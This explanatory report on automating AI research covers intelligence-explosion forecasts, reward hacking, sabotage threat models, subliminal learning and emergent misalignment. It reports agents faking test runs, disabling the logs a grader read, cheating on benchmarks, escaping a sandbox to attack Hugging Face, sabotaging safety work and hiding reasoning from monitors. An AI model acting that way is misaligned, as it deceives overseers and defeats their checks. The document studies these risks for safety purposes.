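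The growth model already includes the difficulty of finding ideas, as the exponent b. Defenders of the hypothesis need to show only that research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Whether it does has to be measured, and the evidence on software is inconclusive. Thorstad's point about resources convincingly shows that growth must stop somewhere, but not that the limit is near. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include a ceiling on software efficiency in their model and still give a 60% chance that an explosion, if one happened, would fit more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year.

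The point about intelligence is harder to answer. Ord observes that the standard model avoids it by describing growth in efficiency, which makes AI researchers more numerous but not necessarily cleverer. Ord treats the result as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But an explosion of this kind depends on large numbers of copies being useful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that standard models assume doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. People or agents must divide research into steps and recombine the results, and some steps have to wait for others. If l falls as R grows, a loop that starts above the threshold can drop below it. The article still considers a technological explosion probable after automation,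 but argues that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

Tasks that only people can do create another limit, by Amdahl's law. If they make up a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, and if they shrink to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency gets more work out of each chip on tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that need a person. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

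Judging what an experiment has shown is a likely candidate for the last of these tasks, given how agents have done on open-ended research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to overcome this soon. They attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that level by November below 4%. All of them now expect AI to become good enough in 2027 that a company would prefer a fully automated research staff to the best human researchers working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their methods also gives a date in 2027, even though it only extends the recent trend and doesn't count any further acceleration from automation. Their forecast therefore depends less on the disputed exponents than on whether the current trend continues.

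Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two estimates of the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts it above 50%. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts it at about 20%. Both think that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning.

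### Less time with each model

Faster progress leaves less time to study one model before the next arrives. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. In the first table's accelerating case, the tenth doubling of software efficiency also takes about 11 weeks. By the end of an equally long assessment, developers would either be able to run the assessed system at half the cost or have already replaced it.

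Even if the loop stays below the threshold, a temporary burst of progress could bring several generations of models in the time that one takes now. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones appear. Safety research, company decisions and public understanding might all fall behind, even if AI sped up some of that work. A lead of a few months over a rival would also become a larger lead in capability, which could make a company less willing to stop and investigate a worrying result.

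In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that if developers have people check all the research that AI systems produce, they lose some of the speed that automation was meant to provide, but if they stop checking before they have good reason to trust the work, they give the systems an opportunity to take power.

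## False results, cheating and sabotage

A research agent can produce false findings in four ways, and how much checking it needs depends on which is involved. It can make an honest error while trying to do the task. It can overstate its results, claiming more than the experiments support, as the InnovationEval agents did when they played down the reruns behind their best scores. It can also engage in reward hacking, which may or may not be deliberate, or sabotage, which is always deliberate. A company can correct an honest error, but proof of sabotage would cast doubt on everything else the agent had done.

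*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda, divides reward hacking into gaming a badly specified reward and tampering with the process that computes it. An agent games the reward when it writes a program that gives right answers only for the inputs in the test, and tampers with the process when it edits the test.

### Telling them apart

It can be hard to tell whether a single wrong result is fraud or a mistake. While working on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported tests that it had never run. In one case it wrote a test command and its results as ordinary text, then said that all six tests had passed, without having used any tool. This tended to happen when the prompt had grown very long, which suggests that the model had lost track of the difference between using a tool and describing its use.

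Patterns across many tasks are more informative. The table shows the pattern to expect from each kind and the evidence that would best identify that kind.

| Kind | Pattern over many tasks | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Mistakes lower the score about as often as they raise it | The agent makes the same mistakes when nothing depends on the score |
| Overstatement | The experiments are real, but the report leaves out unfavourable ones | The full log of runs contradicts the write-up |
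| Reward hacking | The score rises while other measures of the same goal do not | The behaviour becomes rarer when the agent cannot see or affect the score |
| Sabotage | Work is worse where success would hinder an aim of the agent's own | The agent does better on equally hard work with a different purpose |

Transcripts can show whether an agent recognised a rule before breaking it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat, and all five cheated. In examples from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. Asking the models afterwards was less useful, because they described their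 behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used another language model to search the transcripts for cheating and treats the rates it measured as lower bounds, since that model may have missed some cases.

### Why repeated selection favours flaws

Research agents try many versions and keep the best, which can produce false results even if no single attempt is dishonest. Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a program, all with a true score of 70, and each test result includes a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest result will be about 75 on average, so the agent will report an improvement of about five points that does not exist.

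Now suppose that the test also has a flaw, and that 2% of versions happen to exploit it. Those versions have a true quality of only 60 but score about 90. A single attempt has a 2% chance of exploiting the flaw. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one version exploits it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

and any version that does will beat all the others. A search in which cheating is rare at each step will therefore usually end with a cheat. If the winner becomes the starting point for the next round, later versions can inherit the exploit. None of this requires the agent to know that the flaw exists. An agent that does notice the flaw, and aims for it, will get there much sooner.

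### How often agents cheat

Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking by the AIDE² agents on a type of task the outer loop had never used to select them. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that do core calculations on a graphics chip. Each agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The team then put the kernels into the training code of three real networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

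By this rule, the starting agent hacked the reward on 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and network. The agent from step 47 did so on 39% and the final agent on 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's human-built agent. The final agent therefore hacked the reward on about nine fewer combinations than the starting agent, but only about three fewer than the human-built one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

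The decline is encouraging because the loop selected agents only for their scores, which could well have favoured cheating. Nobody knows which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is that the final agent adds a reminder to every coding prompt that a private test will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. However, the rule would count a kernel as a hack even if an agent had innocently tuned it too closely to the test, so the decline may partly reflect better engineering. Even for the final agent, about a third of the combinations failed the check.

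The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clearer case of tampering. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 150 rounds with a new goal of stopping the false reports of tool use. A hidden check scored each agent out of 2, using the system's records of actual tool use. One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications by disabling the record-keeping that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave that part alone. The underlying problem remained, but a developer who looked only at the scores would have chosen the agent that tampered.

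The broadest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), which gives further figures.

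| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order near the top means little. The gap between the top and the bottom is too wide to be noise, though. Google has models at both 8.0% and 62.8%, so knowing who developed a model is a poor guide to its result. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

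Gray Swan tests ordinary tasks and uses a broad definition of cheating, so its rates may not carry over to research. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Cheating also varies widely with the setting. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an earlier version of the model that cheated least often in Gray Swan's tests carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessors. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no real system was involved.

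Cheating has already caused harm outside a test, which shows that an agent can do serious damage while trying only to raise its score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to cheat the benchmark's automatic scorer.

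### What reduces cheating

The simplest measure is to tell agents not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no such instruction, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and excluding them lowered the pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest prompt, a list of prohibited behaviours with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the prompt than without it, so developers still have to check whether agents follow such instructions.

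Hidden scores make a flaw harder to find and exploit. Zhang and colleagues saw more reward hacking when agents could read the code that checked their work. In the numerical example, the exploiting version would score about 60 on a second test without the flaw, below an honest version. But a hidden test doesn't protect against flaws it shares with the visible test, and it becomes less independent each time developers use it to choose between versions.

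Replication mainly corrects for luck. If the agent tested each version 25 times and averaged the results, the random error would shrink to 0.4 and the illusory gain from five points to one. The exploit would still score about 90, because the flaw in the test affects every run in the same way. Replication catches exploits only if it changes the test, for example by having other people write new code or by trying the result in its intended setting. The kernel study did the latter. Such replication is often too expensive when it requires another full-size training run.

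Denying an agent permission to change its grader should prevent it from tampering with the grader directly, but the grader's inputs need protection too. The agent that tampered in the Darwin Gödel Machine left the grader unaltered and changed the records that the grader read. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had listed this among the ways to interfere with a reward, along with influencing the feedback from which the reward model learns, changing the code that computes the reward and overwriting the stored result. Even if the grader and its inputs are protected, an agent can exploit any flaws in the grader.

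Catching a cheat may not stop others from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that could see their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected.

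Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Many research agents learn from a shared history of attempts, so developers should probably remove known cheats from that history instead of just marking them as failures. However, removing them would make it harder for people to investigate what went wrong.

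### The argument for sabotage

All the cheating described so far could come from an agent whose only goal is to finish its task with a high score. Sabotage requires more than this goal, and the argument that a research agent might sabotage its work has four premises.

The first is that the agent has an aim of its own that lasts beyond a single task and that the research could help or hinder. Training can make a model seek reward in general, but such a model is more likely to cheat than to sabotage, because it has no reason to spoil an experiment that would score well. To sabotage such an experiment, it would need to want something that a successful result would threaten, such as keeping an aim that a new safety method might reveal or remove.

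The second premise is that the agent understands its situation. It has to recognise that it is an AI system whose work will affect later models, and have some idea of when people are testing it. This is probably the easiest premise to accept for a capable model, since models learn from large amounts of text about how companies build and test AI.

Third, the agent needs an opportunity, which means doing work that matters with enough skill and freedom to harm it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the opportunity exists, although people and automated reviewers check its work. An agent can deliberately underperform without special access.

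Finally, the sabotage must go undetected until it has done its damage. Agents still fail at many complex coding tasks, so a single deliberate failure would not look suspicious. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. But a company does not have to catch every attempt, because one confirmed case would lead it to investigate the model's other work. This gives a cautious saboteur a reason to act rarely.

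The conclusion requires all four premises to hold, so it is much less likely than any one of them. If each had a probability of 20%, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.16%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%, roughly 40 times as high. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a low estimate for one model may not apply to the next. A more capable model is likely to understand its situation better, be given more important work and be harder to catch, so several of the probabilities rise together.

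### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic assessed this risk in a pilot report on two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage risk more narrowly than the ordinary sense of sabotage, as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered nine routes by which this could happen. Four of them run directly through its own AI research:

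- weak effort across safety research in general
- targeted sabotage of particular safety projects
- hidden weaknesses in code that would help later misaligned models
- tampering with the data used to train later models

The other five cover leaks that harm the developer, a model's escape from the company's control, unauthorised copies running inside the company, sabotage of research at other AI developers, and sabotage of decisions in major governments.

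Anthropic considered the safeguards on each route and also made three general claims, which correspond roughly to three of the premises. The first, against opportunity, was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. The second, against failure to detect, was that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. The third, against the model having an aim of its own, was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The evidence included capability tests, an alignment audit, trials on models that researchers deliberately made misaligned, and the behaviour of released models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

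METR agreed with that conclusion after reading the unredacted report and an internal critique by Anthropic staff, and interviewing key employees. It judged the redactions in the public version reasonable. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and the number of significant issues METR raised fell from six to three.

METR fully accepted the claim about complex tasks but found some of the supporting arguments weak. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because people would then use it less and give it less access. METR replied that a misaligned model might conceal its abilities, or mislead researchers about the trend, while waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also said that its training for reliable performance would make such pretence difficult. METR wanted more detail, since training on short tasks might not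 stop a model from deliberately underperforming on long ones.

The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Models such as Opus 4 write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which people or other models can read. If a complicated plan needs written reasoning, a reader has a good chance of finding it. METR thought this argument failed for simple thoughts, such as a preference for one outcome or a suspicion that the current task is a test. A model could act on these "instinctually", without writing them down, especially if training had shaped what appears in the chain of thought. METR therefore mostly but not fully agreed with the claims about concealment and goals. It still considered significant hidden reasoning unlikely in Opus 4, judging by earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

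In a later review, of Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time its main objection concerned the alignment assessment, the tests that look for misaligned behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work, so a good result doesn't necessarily show that the model is safe. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be others. Its recommendations included deeper investigation of test recognition and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

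METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a released model, but a company has no such record for a model it uses only internally. Public use is also weaker evidence about sabotage of AI research than about other risks, because few members of the public ask a model to help build or test its successors.

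The argument from limited ability has weakened quickly. Anthropic's first report relied partly on Opus 4 being unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes, but public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. A similar case for a current model has to rely much more on evidence about its aims and on the company's ability to catch it misbehaving, the two areas where METR had the most doubts.

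## How faults can pass from one model to the next

A research agent that writes a later model's training data, designs its tasks or grades its answers can harm that model without sabotaging it, by passing on traits that nobody chose. Close inspection can reveal some of these faults, such as a wrong number in a simulator or a false statement in a dataset. Others are much harder to find, because the data that carry them look harmless or because the later model behaves well whenever someone is grading it.

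### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pick up another's preferences from lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
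3. They fine-tune (train further) a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, and may bring up owls in answers to everyday questions. How often this happens depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all its weights, and 87% of the time when training could make only a very simple change to each weight matrix.

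Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A model uses many of the same weights for every subject, so a change that increases its preference for owls also slightly changes the numbers it writes. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is u + v, and its answer to a number question is u. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights to 0.1, so its preference becomes 0.2 and its answer 0.1. A student with the same starting weights learns to answer 0.1 by raising u to 0.1. This also raises its preference for owls to 0.1, although its training never involved owls. If the student were a different model, its answer might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect its preference for owls, and it would learn only the answer.

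The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's answers to the number questions respond to each weight. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step towards the teacher's answers changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

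Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the questions are about. So if Δ came from a small training step that raised a score for liking owls, the student's step will tend to raise that score too. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap may not be positive.

Transfer can occur between models that started from different weights, although it is usually much weaker than between models that started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, but later work did. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the results for Pythia, a small open model. The gain is the rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal.

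| How the student differed from the teacher | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the last group, one student gained 61 points, so strong transfer between separately trained models is rare but possible. Part of the signal is just how often each number appears, which is simpler than the theory might suggest. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. OLMo, a larger model, acquired only 5% to 36%.

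The theory covers a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl teacher was only given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction works much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations that pass between a model's layers. Fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Different models represent the same concept in different ways, which would explain why one model's numbers usually have little effect on a different model.

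Researchers have disagreed about whether this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed subliminal learning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and learning a simple correction to them. Feng and colleagues corrected an error in that analysis and showed that other constraints on training and a larger number of different examples have the same effect. They suspect that all of these favour simple solutions, and a general love of cats may explain thousands of slightly odd number sequences more simply than a separate adjustment for each. Adjusting all the weights therefore does not guarantee safety when the dataset is very large.

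The experiments by Nief and colleagues also showed how easily a test could miss an inherited trait. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and began each training prompt with a line that introduced the model as ChatGPT. When the test prompts began with the same line, 97.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers about preferences mentioned wolves. The share fell to 0.9%, lower than before the fine-tuning, when the line introduced the model as Qwen.

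Traits that matter more than harmless animal preferences can pass on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters than the original model, and a revised setup raised the gain to 32.5 points. The paper also reports the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger.

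A model can even pass on a preference by choosing among answers that other people or models wrote. In a method called logit-linear selection, the teacher looks at existing pairs of answers to a prompt p, where r⁺ is the preferred answer and r⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the probability the teacher gives to an answer, and s an instruction such as "you love owls". Each pair gets the score

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)],

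which measures how much the instruction moves the teacher towards the preferred answer. A student that trains on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference. An agent that only filters data for its successor could presumably have a similar effect by accident, if its own preferences influence what it keeps.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A second route starts with data that are plainly bad, but only in one narrow way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found it in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason step by step.

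The reinforcement learning result matters for automated research because agents now write training tasks in bulk, and many of those tasks have flaws that reward cheating. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, told 80,000 Hours about a model Anthropic trained that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. When Anthropic's researchers had the model help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

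The leading explanation is that training changes what kind of character the model plays. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning in effect favors those most likely to produce the new examples. Suppose a malicious assistant is at first 10,000 times less plausible than a helpful one, but twice as likely to write each insecure program. After 14 programs, the odds have shifted by a factor of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, so the malicious assistant is now more plausible. Fine-tuning does not literally calculate these odds, but Wang and colleagues found internal features linked to such personas, and Evans said that a model sometimes took on what the model itself called a "bad boy persona".

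This account does not explain why the model becomes broadly misaligned, since an assistant that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful would fit the training data equally well. Training does not seem to produce such an assistant easily. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that fitted the data as well as the others but stayed better aligned. They also found that misalignment varied between questions, and that the original model's activations on a question helped to predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. This might eventually help developers choose which questions to test.

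Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that developers can get the narrow solution by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. But Feng and colleagues found that such penalties strengthen subliminal learning, so a measure that limits one kind of inherited fault may worsen another.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can produce an unwanted trait without any bad examples. A model that receives a score for every attempt may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. This is called reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

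Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that its grader prefers a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use that style, then

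gap = R₁ − R₂

is positive when the model sides with its grader. The documents have to set the grader against someone else. A model that heard only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, and follow it for their sake.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, but their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. In the clearest example, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version's choice depended much more on this belief, with figures of 87% and 9%.

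Reward hacking seems to make this worse. On one measure of coding style, an open OpenAI model had an average gap of 33 percentage points in favour of the grader, while a copy that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests had a gap of 86 points. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models had apparently learned a general habit of satisfying graders as well as a specific exploit.

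The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the documents did not suit it. They had to revise their own documents many times before the method worked reliably.

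When an earlier model supplies the grades, its successor has a reason to learn that model's particular tastes and mistakes.

### Why some traits spread

Training favours some traits over others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

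A simple calculation shows why having more environments can favor reward-seeking. Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds, divided evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment is reinforced by 5 points in every round there, while reward-seeking is reinforced by 1 point in every round everywhere. With one environment, the trick gets 5,000 points and reward-seeking gets 1,000. With 100 environments, each trick is useful in only ten rounds and gets 50 points, while reward-seeking still gets 1,000. In this example the totals are equal at five environments, and reward-seeking leads when there are more. *Physics of RL*, which studies a more careful toy model, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

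Agents that generate thousands of training environments could therefore encourage reward-seeking even if every environment works properly. But the calculation applies equally to good habits that are useful everywhere, such as checking one's work. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. These models did better than a baseline given the same computing power on over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour, and that none of them is certain to arise, or even close to certain.

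### Whether faults build up over generations

If each model can pass faults to the next, it may seem that they must accumulate. Whether they do depends on how many each generation removes. Let x be the number of faults in one model. Its successor inherits them and picks up e new ones, and developers then remove a fraction c of the total:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)(xₙ + e)

The number stops changing when the faults removed equal the faults added, which happens at

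x* = e(1 − c) / c.

The table assumes that the first model has no faults and that each generation adds ten.

| Fraction removed, c | Faults after 5 generations | Level at which they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | They never settle |
| 0.1 | 37 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Faults therefore do not grow without limit as long as developers remove a constant fraction of them, however small. But they can settle at a high level, and developers can learn little about that level from a few good generations. If c is 0.1, for example, the fifth model has well under half of the faults that later models will have.

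This changes if old faults create new ones, as when a model with a mistaken belief writes flawed tests for its successor. Suppose each inherited fault produces g more. The equation becomes

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)[(1 + g)xₙ + e],

and the number settles only if c is greater than g/(1 + g). If every four inherited faults produce one more, developers have to remove more than 20% in each generation, or faults will increase without limit.

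### How many faults developers remove

In this model, c covers every way a fault can disappear, including a successor's failure to pick it up. In subliminal learning between unrelated models, that failure alone may remove most of the trait. In the Pythia experiments, changing both the starting weights and the order of the data cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 0.8, a loss of about 98%. The loss in OLMo was about 74%. Both figures probably understate the loss, because the medians leave out students that did not clearly acquire the preference. A company that builds several releases on one pre-trained model would not get this protection.

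Filtering the training data does not reliably remove faults. Rosser and Lee tried to remove a range of habits from OLMo, such as frequent use of bold text, by deleting the training examples that displayed them, but this had little effect on most of them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini models had acquired from the example answers in their training data, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, filtering out examples did not remove these two traits, but having a different model write the answers did. Engels and Nanda could not identify which examples carried the traits. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

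Using a different teacher is therefore one promising way to raise c, although the new teacher may have faults of its own. Replacing the teacher may help most where example answers shape a model's character more than reinforcement learning does. Google DeepMind found that example answers had the greater influence on most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but cautioned that other models may differ.

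Developers can also test the finished model and retrain it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had reduced ten kinds of alignment failure while preserving the models' measured abilities, and that their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is good evidence that one round of correction can remove many known faults. However, Anthropic did not test whether the improvement lasts through the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a successor would normally go through.

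Retraining is least reliable against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model punished for a bad action may keep its underlying motive and learn only that graders penalise that action in that setting. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not learn to treat what the grader rewards as different from what its developers want. The researchers note that this technique can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other settings.

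Since c differs so much between kinds of fault, using an average can be badly misleading. Suppose each generation introduces ten new faults. Nine are easy to find, and developers remove 90% of that kind each generation. The tenth is hard to find, and they remove only 5% of that kind. The average removal rate for new faults is 81.5%, which would leave about 2.3 faults in the long run. In fact, the easy faults settle at 1 and the hard ones at 19. The total of 20 is almost nine times the estimate based on the average, and 95% of them are faults that the tests usually miss.

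Developers could estimate c for each kind of fault by planting known examples in an early model and checking how many survive in its successor. They would have to use tests that the earlier model did not help write, and run them under the same prompts and conditions as real use. Otherwise, they could miss the traits that survive best.

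## Whether agents can do the alignment research

People may not be able to do the research needed to find and remove faults in each new model as fast as agents produce new models. Some AI developers therefore want agents to do the safety research too. They would start with agents they have good reason to trust, use them to study and correct the next model, and hand over more of the work as their trust grew.

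A typical plan has four steps, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a critical paper from AISI:

1. Developers build agents that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations for alignment research. They confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden aim.
2. The agents and human researchers study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming.
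3. If the probability is low enough, developers deploy that model and use it to help assess the one after it.
4. Once agents are better than people at every relevant task, they take over primary responsibility for the research.

The plan relies on each model being only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessors can do the extra research it requires. It also relies on every assessment being correct, because a model that developers wrongly clear will help assess the next one.

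Companies have handed ordinary research over to AI faster than decisions about safety. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of research and development at Anthropic, up from under 1% in February 2026, but that people still set the overall direction and decide whether to deploy a model. The paper also quotes OpenAI's Pachocki, who wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

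### The case for trying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) makes a detailed case for automation. He argues that building superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on people, safety researchers will probably run out of time unless developers hold back, which he doubts they will do for long.

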